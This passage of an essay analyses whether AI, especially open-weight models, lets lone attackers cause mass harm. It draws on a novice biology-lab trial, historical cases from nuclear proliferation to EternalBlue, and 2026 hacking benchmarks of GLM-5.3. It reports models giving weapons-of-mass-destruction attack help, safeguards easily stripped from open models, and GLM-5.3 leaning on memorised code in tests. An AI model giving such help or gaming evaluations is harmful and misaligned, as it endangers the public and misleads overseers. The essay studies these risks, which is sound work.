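The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) adds that an attack this complicated gives security services a good chance of noticing the preparations. That chance would shrink if an AI model could give an attacker the advice they would otherwise need from colleagues and suppliers, any of whom might call the police.

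These failures show that money, territory and science degrees were not enough. They are weaker evidence about what a similar group could do now, since expert advice is one thing these groups lacked. Bergen remembers that American officials badly overestimated the same threat after 2001, when it helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. He still thinks AI has changed the situation, partly because the alarm now comes from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. That is a weak reason to trust the alarm, because AI companies also make their products sound powerful when they call them dangerous.

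### Can AI replace hands-on knowledge?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that a major reason biological weapons programmes fail is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Written instructions were rarely enough, even for professionals. In the Soviet Union, a new plant took years to reproduce an anthrax weapon that another facility had already made, even though it received documents and experienced staff. She also found that success depended on stable teams whose members learned from one another, which is difficult in secretive organisations. If she is right, a chatbot helps mainly with knowledge that was already written down.

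Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is less reassured. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) he warns that thousands of people may soon be able to cause new pandemics. Researchers publish more and more of what an attacker would need to know, standard tools replace techniques that used to require rare skill, and companies sell services that once required a specialised laboratory. Safeguards on those services are uneven. In an MIT study that Esvelt worked on and Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

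Ouagrham-Gormley and Esvelt are partly discussing different threats. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are mostly programmes to make reliable weapons in large quantities. Reliability matters less for the contagious germ that Esvelt fears, because a single release could be enough. The thousands of people he refers to are also mostly scientifically trained, and Amodei expects that group to have little interest in mass murder. Neither Ouagrham-Gormley nor Esvelt settles whether AI can give an untrained person the necessary skills.

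### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that represent steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' filters for dangerous biology were switched off for the trial.

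The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

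Only nine people completed the sequence, so the main comparison could show very little. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. After seeing how hard the tasks were, they recalculated the trial's chance of detecting an effect. The chance was only 36% if AI doubled the odds of completing the sequence, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% if AI tripled the odds.

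A further analysis, not planned in advance, combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial help, and the estimated probability that AI helps at all is 86%.

In the same analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If a 1.4-fold gain on each of three tasks multiplied, the gain on all three would be 2.7-fold. A likely reason for the smaller figure is that AI did not help equally with every task. On one task in the sequence, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants with AI were no more likely to finish it than those without it.

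Both groups of novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work with cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never gave a model a photograph of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to ask good questions or recognise a bad answer.

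The trial may understate the danger because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study in their own time, whereas a determined attacker could spend a year on the problem. It may also overstate it because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Nor did participants have to hide from the police.

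The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. A doubling of the success rate is well within the uncertainty, so the trial doesn't show that such models were useless. It also provides little evidence about the models available now. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial.

### What developers and terrorists report

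Developers make stronger claims about their models. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In January 2026 he added that, without safeguards, models were probably close to being able to help someone with a STEM degree outside biology produce a biological weapon from start to finish. In June, according to CTC Sentinel, Altman and Hassabis warned that some AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures.

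A doubling is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, but a tripling is slightly above the upper end of their range for a typical task. However, Altman and Hassabis were talking about answers to questions, and the trial showed most clearly that good answers do not automatically help a beginner in the lab. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, as small or short. A comparable trial with the models of late 2026 would be much more informative than either the developers' warnings or the 2025 results.

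Evidence on planning is also mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) compares two publications from 2024. A study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant improvement in plans for a biological attack when people used AI, while the Center for a New American Security warned that AI could speed up attackers' work by helping with failed experiments. The paper attributes the difference to the studies' methods and what they measured. Its own assessment is that AI will meaningfully increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, though with especially high uncertainty about biology.

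AI may also help people who already have expertise. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* cites an Anthropic report about a scientist who used Claude to plan research that could have made bird flu more transmissible. This may have been ordinary, if risky, science. But if AI mostly helps experts, it increases the damage a rare malicious specialist could do and gives Amodei's loner little help.

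The question matters in practice because safeguards do not reliably stop AI models from helping with attacks. According to CTC Sentinel, Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave real assistance towards an attack. The test did not measure whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

Terrorists use AI, though so far for conventional violence. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that her interviewees had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and learn from failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." She notes that none of this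 has yet led to the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI safety experts fear.

Her interviews show that Boko Haram adopted chatbots quickly, which complicates the sceptics' case. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical, because terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That is a good reason to doubt that many of them will try to engineer a virus, but chatbots are themselves cheap and accessible. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) concludes that AI companies should treat help with conventional attacks about as seriously as help with chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

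### Predictions about a first major attack

The Belfer Center paper from October 2026, which Juelich co-wrote, tries to explain in advance how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. It looks for mistakes by developers, governments and the companies that distribute models, describes two hypothetical attacks, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. The predictions are about how the first such attack would happen, so they can't be fully tested until there is one. For example, a long period without an attack would not refute a prediction about the kind of model an attacker would use.

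Stephen Casper, the paper's lead author, explained its reasoning in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attacker to use an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because a company that combines all the known protections can make its model very hard to misuse consistently.

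An attacker using an open-weight model may not have to defeat its safeguards, because someone else may already have removed them. Casper says that removing them costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that people regularly publish the modified models. He counts about 15,000 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Most are presumably too weak to help with anything difficult, so the count shows that safeguards are easy to remove, but not how many dangerous models exist.

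Casper thinks a major attack will happen eventually, and that the risk could be credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. He is much more confident about hacking than about biology or chemistry, where there has been less open research and no major incident. But he cites the 2025 Red Fort attack in India as a case where people consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin.

The threshold of 50 casualties is far below the catastrophes in Amodei's argument. Mateen's shooting would have passed it, and a cyberattack that cost $1 billion and hurt nobody would also count. A first major attack could therefore confirm all nine of the paper's predictions without showing that AI had made mass killing easier. To show that, investigators would have to establish what the attacker could have done without AI. Someone like Ivins might have been able to do almost all of it, but if an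 untrained loner released a working pathogen, that would be strong evidence that the old link between ability and motive had broken.

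## What happened when other dangerous technologies spread?

The spread of dangerous technologies has had very different results, because the technologies differ enormously in what they require and in how much harm one person can do with them. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted a nuclear bomb, and in 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium there, but it never got much further. A much poorer group could have bought rifles or dynamite, and today it could download the tools that professional hackers use.

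### Nuclear weapons

President John F. Kennedy feared that nuclear weapons would spread quickly. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, he told a press conference on 21 March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Four months later he made an argument close to Bostrom's. In a speech reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), he asked Americans to picture these weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible", and warned that a madman might launch a single bomb.

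Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, estimates that they had a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because the plants that produce enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to hide. Keeping the knowledge secret helped much less. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that it soon leaked, and that even countries of modest means, such as North Korea and Pakistan, could build a bomb if they were determined enough.

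Scarce material has kept the bomb away from private groups, but it does not explain why so few governments have one. Most governments that could have built a bomb decided not to. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) cites an estimate that more than forty countries were already able to make nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that started a programme and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. One of those 10, South Africa, dismantled its bombs around 1990.

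The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave them one reason. Five recognised nuclear states pledged not to spread the weapons, and the other members pledged not to develop them. The treaty has 191 members, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2024). Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea has withdrawn. But the treaty was weak at first. The Asterisk article, republished by Bunk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and France, China and several countries with weapons programmes stayed out.

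For America's allies, protection may have mattered more. Waltz thought the most effective way to persuade a country to forgo the bomb was to guarantee its security, especially with American troops on its soil. Gartzke and Kroenig report that a 2014 study by Bleek and Lorber supports this. They also report that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency has made proliferation more likely. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) explains the spread of the bomb through dealings between countries that sell nuclear technology, countries that want it and powers that block sales. Competition between suppliers could have spread the bomb further, but the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent this.

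These efforts make it hard to say whether Kennedy was wrong. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that governments' fear of civilian nuclear programmes helped to keep those programmes peaceful, because it led to policies that made a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly for a country that attempted one. The paper calls the belief that civilian programmes lead to proliferation at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". The 16 nuclear powers that never appeared are therefore poor evidence that experts exaggerate, although nobody can say how many there would have been without the alarm.

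The controls may not last. SIPRI reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without a final document, for the third time in a row. Herzog (2025) describes an arms race between technologies that make nuclear weapons easier to build and those that make attempts to build them easier to detect.

### The A. Q. Khan network

The most serious failure of these controls began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the uranium enrichment company Urenco. He took home what he had learned about its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and used it to build Pakistan's programme. He then spent more than a decade selling the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of middlemen. Libya also bought a warhead design. In October 2003, after American and British intelligence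 had penetrated the network, the authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February.

This fits the worst-actor argument, because every other supplier's caution mattered less once Khan was willing to sell. But his customers gained less than one might expect. Libya had been buying for years and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor. Designs and parts were of limited use without the industry and engineers to go with them, whereas someone who stole an AI model would need only rented chips to run it.

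### Do more nuclear states mean more danger?

Waltz thought people worried too much about the spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that a nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attack. Deterrence, in his view, needs only leaders who care about catastrophic losses, not wise leaders or elaborate calculations. He expected weak states to be more cautious than strong ones, and observed that it was NATO that planned to use nuclear weapons if its conventional troops could not hold. He concluded that gradual spread was better than either rapid spread or none.

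Scott Sagan, another political scientist, took the opposite view in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate that he and Waltz later published. In his chapter, "More Will Be Worse", he accepts that a nuclear war would be in nobody's interest, but argues that this is not enough to rule one out, because the weapons are managed by large organisations, which often fail to act in their country's interest. For deterrence to be stable, a state must not attack its rival while the rival is still building a bomb, both sides need forces that can survive a first strike, and nobody must fire a weapon by accident or without authority. Sagan expects military organisations to fall short on all three unless civilians control them firmly. For example, officers tend to prefer fighting now to fighting later, and to follow routines even when circumstances have changed. He looked for such problems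 first in the United States, reasoning that if they occurred in a professional military under strong civilian control, they would probably be worse elsewhere.

Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world safer. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Waltz, who thought it does, has to be right every time and Sagan only once. This is the same argument as the one that the most reckless actor decides the outcome, applied to governments.

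So far, Waltz has been right every time. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, but SIPRI reports that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. The episode can be read as support for Waltz, because of the restraint, or for Sagan, because of the attack. The largest possible catastrophe does not depend on the newest or least stable nuclear states, since the United States and Russia hold about 83% of usable warheads.

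Waltz's argument gives little reassurance about AI, because it works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker fears retaliation. Unlike a government, which has territory to lose, an anonymous person with a downloaded model may have nothing that anyone can threaten, and a member of the apocalyptic residual would not fear retaliation anyway. Waltz also valued slow spread because it gave states time to get used to their weapons. When he wrote, the number of nuclear states had grown to seven in 35 years, whereas published AI models trail the leading ones by only months. Sagan's argument applies more easily to AI, since AI companies are also organisations with routines and internal rivalries.

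### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and miners, builders and anarchists quickly found it useful. *Power to the People*, by the terrorism specialist Audrey Kurth Cronin, argues that dynamite and the AK-47 rifle both inadvertently encouraged violent movements that killed millions. According to Air University Press's summary of the book, the inventions such movements adopt are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and no longer at the cutting edge. Violent groups rarely have the resources to invent complex weapons, so they buy or steal older ones, or find new uses for ordinary products.

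*SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023) describes Cronin's distinction between closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments or other forces keep from the public, and open ones, as dynamite was, which almost anyone can get. According to War on the Rocks, the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings Cronin examined took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory. This suggests that attackers used whatever was available nearby, but the pattern could also have arisen because factories and political violence were both concentrated near large cities.

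History News Network describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings with better methods. The authorities were slow to anticipate these attacks, partly because government experts had not managed to make such small bombs themselves. Cronin dates this wave of terrorism from 1867 to 1934 and says cooperation between police and intelligence services, especially in Europe, was essential to defeating it. Governments also began to license the manufacture and sale of explosives.

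The limited power of each bomb mattered at least as much. One of the worst attacks of the period, outside the Morgan Bank in New York in 1920, killed 40 people, according to Stiles. A country can survive many attacks of that size.

The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov in 1949, and Cronin classes it as a closed technology because a state developed and controlled it. It became the most widely distributed firearm in history largely because the Soviet Union and its allies gave away rifles and production licences. Open-weight models also begin in well-funded organisations that choose to give them away, and like the Soviet Union, these organisations cannot take back what they have released.

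Stiles reports an estimate that the AK-47 and its descendants kill about 250,000 people a year, more than the atomic bombs killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The figure is rough, and many of the killers would have used a different gun without one, so these rifles added far fewer deaths than the total. But it shows that a weapon can do enormous harm even when no single user causes much of it. Better body armour and medical care have reduced deaths among soldiers but do little for civilians.

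Small weapons generally have small effects, but how much harm one attacker can do depends partly on how others respond. In 1914 Gavrilo Princip killed two people with a pistol in Sarajevo, and governments' reactions turned the murders into a world war.

### Commercial drones

Small commercial drones have every trait on Cronin's list. The Islamic State bought hobby models, and in October 2016 one it had fitted with explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. During the battle for Mosul, the group regularly used drones to drop small bombs on Iraqi troops. In 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, who was unhurt. That December, reports of drones over Gatwick airport, near London, disrupted about 1,000 flights, and the police never identified a culprit. In October 2023 explosive drones killed more than 80 people at a military graduation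 ceremony in Homs, Syria, but such attacks rarely kill so many.

Defenders reacted fairly quickly. When 13 drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, Russia said it shot down seven and took control of the other six electronically. DJI, the largest manufacturer, programmed its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria. Like the safeguards on an open-weight model, this restriction worked only until somebody modified the software. It also depended on DJI being willing to keep it, and in January 2025 the company replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings.

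The defence has not gained a permanent advantage either. In Ukraine, where both armies use small drones in huge numbers, jamming became so common that operators began to steer some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect. Attacks by small groups have been limited because each drone carries little and usually needs a person to fly it. If software could fly hundreds at once, a single attacker could do much more damage.

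### Leaked hacking tools

The closest precedent for a stolen or published AI model is EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that could break into computers running Microsoft Windows. *WannaCry ransomware attack* recounts that the US National Security Agency discovered the flaw and used it for its own operations instead of reporting it to Microsoft. A group called the Shadow Brokers then obtained the exploit and published it, after which anyone could copy it for free.

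Adaptive Security's *WannaCry Ransomware* reports that Microsoft released a patch to fix the flaw on 14 March 2017, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and WannaCry appeared on 12 May. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Microsoft explained that such attacks usually depend on somebody opening a malicious file, whereas WannaCry used the public EternalBlue exploit code to spread between computers by itself. It reached more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries, including some in hospitals and railway stations.

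Everyone had thus had an adaptation buffer of 59 days since the patch, and 28 since the leak. *Reimagining the WannaCry Cyberattack* (2017), by RMS, a company that models risks for insurers, estimates that about 0.1% of the roughly 400 million Windows 7 computers in active use became infected, because the patch already protected the great majority. RMS points out that the leak and the attack could have come before the patch. Even a 1% infection rate would then have meant 4 million infected Windows 7 computers. Luck also helped, because a security researcher registered a web address he had found in the code, and this turned out to stop most copies from spreading.

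NotPetya followed on 27 June, more than three months after the patch. It entered companies' networks through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread partly through EternalBlue. Because it also stole passwords, one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network. The shipping company Maersk, which was not the intended target, had to rebuild much of its computer system. Keepnet Labs, a security company, estimates that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage and WannaCry $4 billion to $8 billion, though such figures are rough.

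Two attackers were enough to cause most of the known damage from a tool that anyone could download. The United States and Britain attributed both attacks to states rather than lone individuals, blaming North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. The case supports the claim that an advanced capability can escape from a careful owner and that one user can then do damage worldwide. It gives less support to the idea that ordinary criminals will immediately use such a capability to its full extent. The existence of a defence was also not enough, since both attacks succeeded mainly against organisations that had not protected every computer.

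### Strong encryption

WannaCry locked its victims' files with strong encryption, which American officials had tried to control in the 1990s. They worried that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages. The law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions.

US export controls on encryption did not work well, because encryption requires only mathematics and a computer. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass that feature, and few customers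 wanted the chip. The government lifted most export controls on encryption in 2000.

Strong encryption now protects online payments, medical records and private messages for billions of people. The officials had reason to worry, because criminals and terrorists do use it, and modern ransomware would barely work without it. Police have adapted by attacking devices and services instead of the encryption itself. In 2020, for example, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised crime. The restrictions also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use the weak encryption once meant for export.

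Supporters of open AI models can fairly cite the history of encryption. Governments predicted that wide access would mostly help dangerous people, but most of the benefit went to everyone else. However, encryption has never given one person the means to kill thousands. It conceals what people do and lets them lock data, so a criminal still needs some other way to cause harm. A technology with these limits can spread to the worst actors without letting them decide the outcome.

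### How much does the lack of a catastrophe prove?

Civilisation has survived all these technologies, but that does not show that it will survive the spread of AI. Waltz treated past survival as a reason for optimism about the bomb, and found it odd that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future." Sagan replied that the superpowers had walked across thin ice, and that doing so once did not show that others could do it safely, or that the superpowers could safely continue.

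Waltz's argument is vulnerable to survivorship bias, because only survivors can look back. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each invent a technology with a 50% chance of wiping them out within a century. About 500 survive, and their historians can all truthfully write that nothing terrible happened. Historians in another 1,000 civilisations, where the technology is harmless, write the same thing. A historian chosen at random from the 1,500 surviving civilisations is only twice as likely to live with the harmless technology as with the deadly one, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a technology is safe.

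This applies fully only to a catastrophe that would leave nobody to record it. Dynamite attacks and NotPetya left plenty of people to write about them, so the history of such events is reasonably complete. Nuclear war falls between these two cases.

The history of dynamite has a different weakness as evidence, which is that the bombs were small. If the 1,291 bombings all fell between 1867 and 1934, there were about 19 a year. Most bombers had political aims that mass slaughter would not have served, but if one in a thousand would have used a weapon that could kill a million people, access to such weapons would probably have led to at least one such attack. Read this way, the bombings are a warning that many people will use a weapon once they can get it.

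Near misses are more informative than an absence of disaster because they show how little prevented one. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina while carrying two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. RMS's estimate of how much worse WannaCry could have been uses similar reasoning. These cases can also be read as evidence that safeguards work, since the switch did work and Microsoft had released a patch.

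### What AI shares with these technologies

AI policy has borrowed many ideas from nuclear policy. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman suggested an equivalent of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), held a roundtable on the nuclear age's lessons for AI. According to the Bulletin article, the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, because dozens of firms in many countries develop AI.

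The chips needed to train a model resemble enriched uranium in some ways, but once a model's weights are public, it is more like the leaked exploit EternalBlue or the encryption program PGP, which anyone could copy for free. Chip controls may therefore affect who can build new models without affecting who can use those already released.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is not itself a weapon. AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire, but so does having more people with physics doctorates, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. AI does resemble education in having a vast number of peaceful uses. But a doctorate takes each person years to earn, and that person may refuse to help a murderer, while a model stripped of its safeguards is available to thousands of people at once and will usually do what they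 ask.

Unlike these earlier technologies, AI can supply some of the skill its users lack, although the 2025 trial with novices suggests that this was still difficult in laboratory work. People who bought dynamite had to learn how to use it elsewhere, and Khan's customers lacked the experience to run the machines they bought. AI also lets one user run many copies, whereas rifles and drones have mostly required a willing person for each weapon, which kept the damage from any single extremist low. WannaCry copied itself too, but every copy behaved in the same way, so a single web address could stop most of them. Copies of a capable AI system could try different approaches and change their plans when one failed.

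Open-weight AI therefore spreads most like a leaked hacking tool, but nobody yet knows the limit on what one user could do with it.

| Technology | What was scarce | Who obtained it | Harm one user could do | How society adapted | Did the worst actors decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Ten states, of which nine still have them | Destruction of cities or whole countries | Treaty, inspections, security guarantees, deterrence | Not so far |
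| Dynamite | Little | Industry, then anarchists | Dozens of deaths | Licensing and police cooperation | No |
| Kalashnikov rifles | Little, once states gave them away | Armies, insurgents, criminals | Dozens of deaths | Body armour and medicine, mainly for soldiers | No, the harm came from many users |
| Commercial drones | Nothing | Hobbyists, armies, armed groups | Usually a few deaths, occasionally dozens | Jamming and no-fly software | No |
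| EternalBlue | Nothing, once it leaked | Anyone | Billions of dollars in damage | Patches, unevenly installed | Largely, since two attacks did most of the known damage |
| Strong encryption | Nothing | Almost everyone | Little by itself | Police broke into devices and services | No |
| Open-weight AI | Chips for training, much less after release | Anyone with suitable hardware | Unknown, and different in each field | Still developing | Not yet known |

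## What happened when a freely downloadable model caught up at hacking in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that the company withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

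Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well as Mythos Preview on a hard test of writing exploits. This is the closest we have come to a real trial of the argument about reckless actors, at least for hacking.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic expected many other companies to build models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. On 16 June the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

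The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common type of flaw, at about an eighth of the cost of leading models. But Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, told SC Media in July that the impressive part had always been Mythos Preview's ability to turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit, not detection. He saw no open-weight model that came close.

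Others already thought the open models mattered more. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that no single task holds back most cybercriminals, so a private AI system that helps with many tasks could transform their business. A Lawfare article in June said that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors were unwinnable, and urged governments to prepare for a world in which everybody has one on their desk.

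Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. During that time, only selected security partners had access. Z.ai released the weights around 28 August under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

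*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models and have set no date for lifting that requirement. It adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had trained it on hacking exercises to make it better at finding flaws, so the ability was not entirely accidental. GLM-5.3's scores on exploitation tests more than doubled in two months, even though it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all the improvement came from the later stages of training. A developer can therefore make a published model much more dangerous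 without paying to train a new one.

### What the tests measured

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes both.

Anthropic's main comparison used ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn flaws in V8 into complete working exploits. V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce this difference, and the true success rates could differ by anything from about 6 percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to 3 in GLM-5.3's.

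The other benchmark, Anthropic's own, is harder. A model succeeds if it takes full control of which instructions a program carries out. GLM-5.3 did this in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved none of them.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported. In one case, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit within a day. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of a person's time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The people involved were professionals who knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result, so these cases don't show what a beginner could do.

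Writing an exploit is also only one part of an attack. To steal a company's data, an attacker has to get into its network, move from one computer to another and recover when something fails. Irregular, an AI security company, tests this with simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* also reports that the leading closed models completed nearly all of their scenarios, although the tests were not identical.

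| Tester | What the test measures | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working exploits for flaws in V8 | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full control of a program | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Irregular | Attacks with many steps on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10; Gemini 4 Argon: 12 of 12 |
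| CAISI | Several hacking benchmarks combined | About 4 months behind | Leading American models |

Memory may account for some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to locate them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed. In some of these runs the memory only confirmed what the model had already worked out, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. High scores on famous open-source programs may therefore overstate how well any of these models would do on private software.

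GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, the model that caused the alarm in April, but the best closed models had already moved ahead. Mythos Preview was nearly five months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by July. The near-tie is therefore compatible with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, and with the lag of six to seven months that Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives on Epoch AI's index.

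Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits commercially if governments become wary of open weights. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead. Still, their results agree fairly well with each other and with Irregular's, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate how closely a free rival matches a model it had treated as exceptional. The safeguards meant to make GLM-5.3 refuse malicious requests proved weak.

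### Six versions of Firefox

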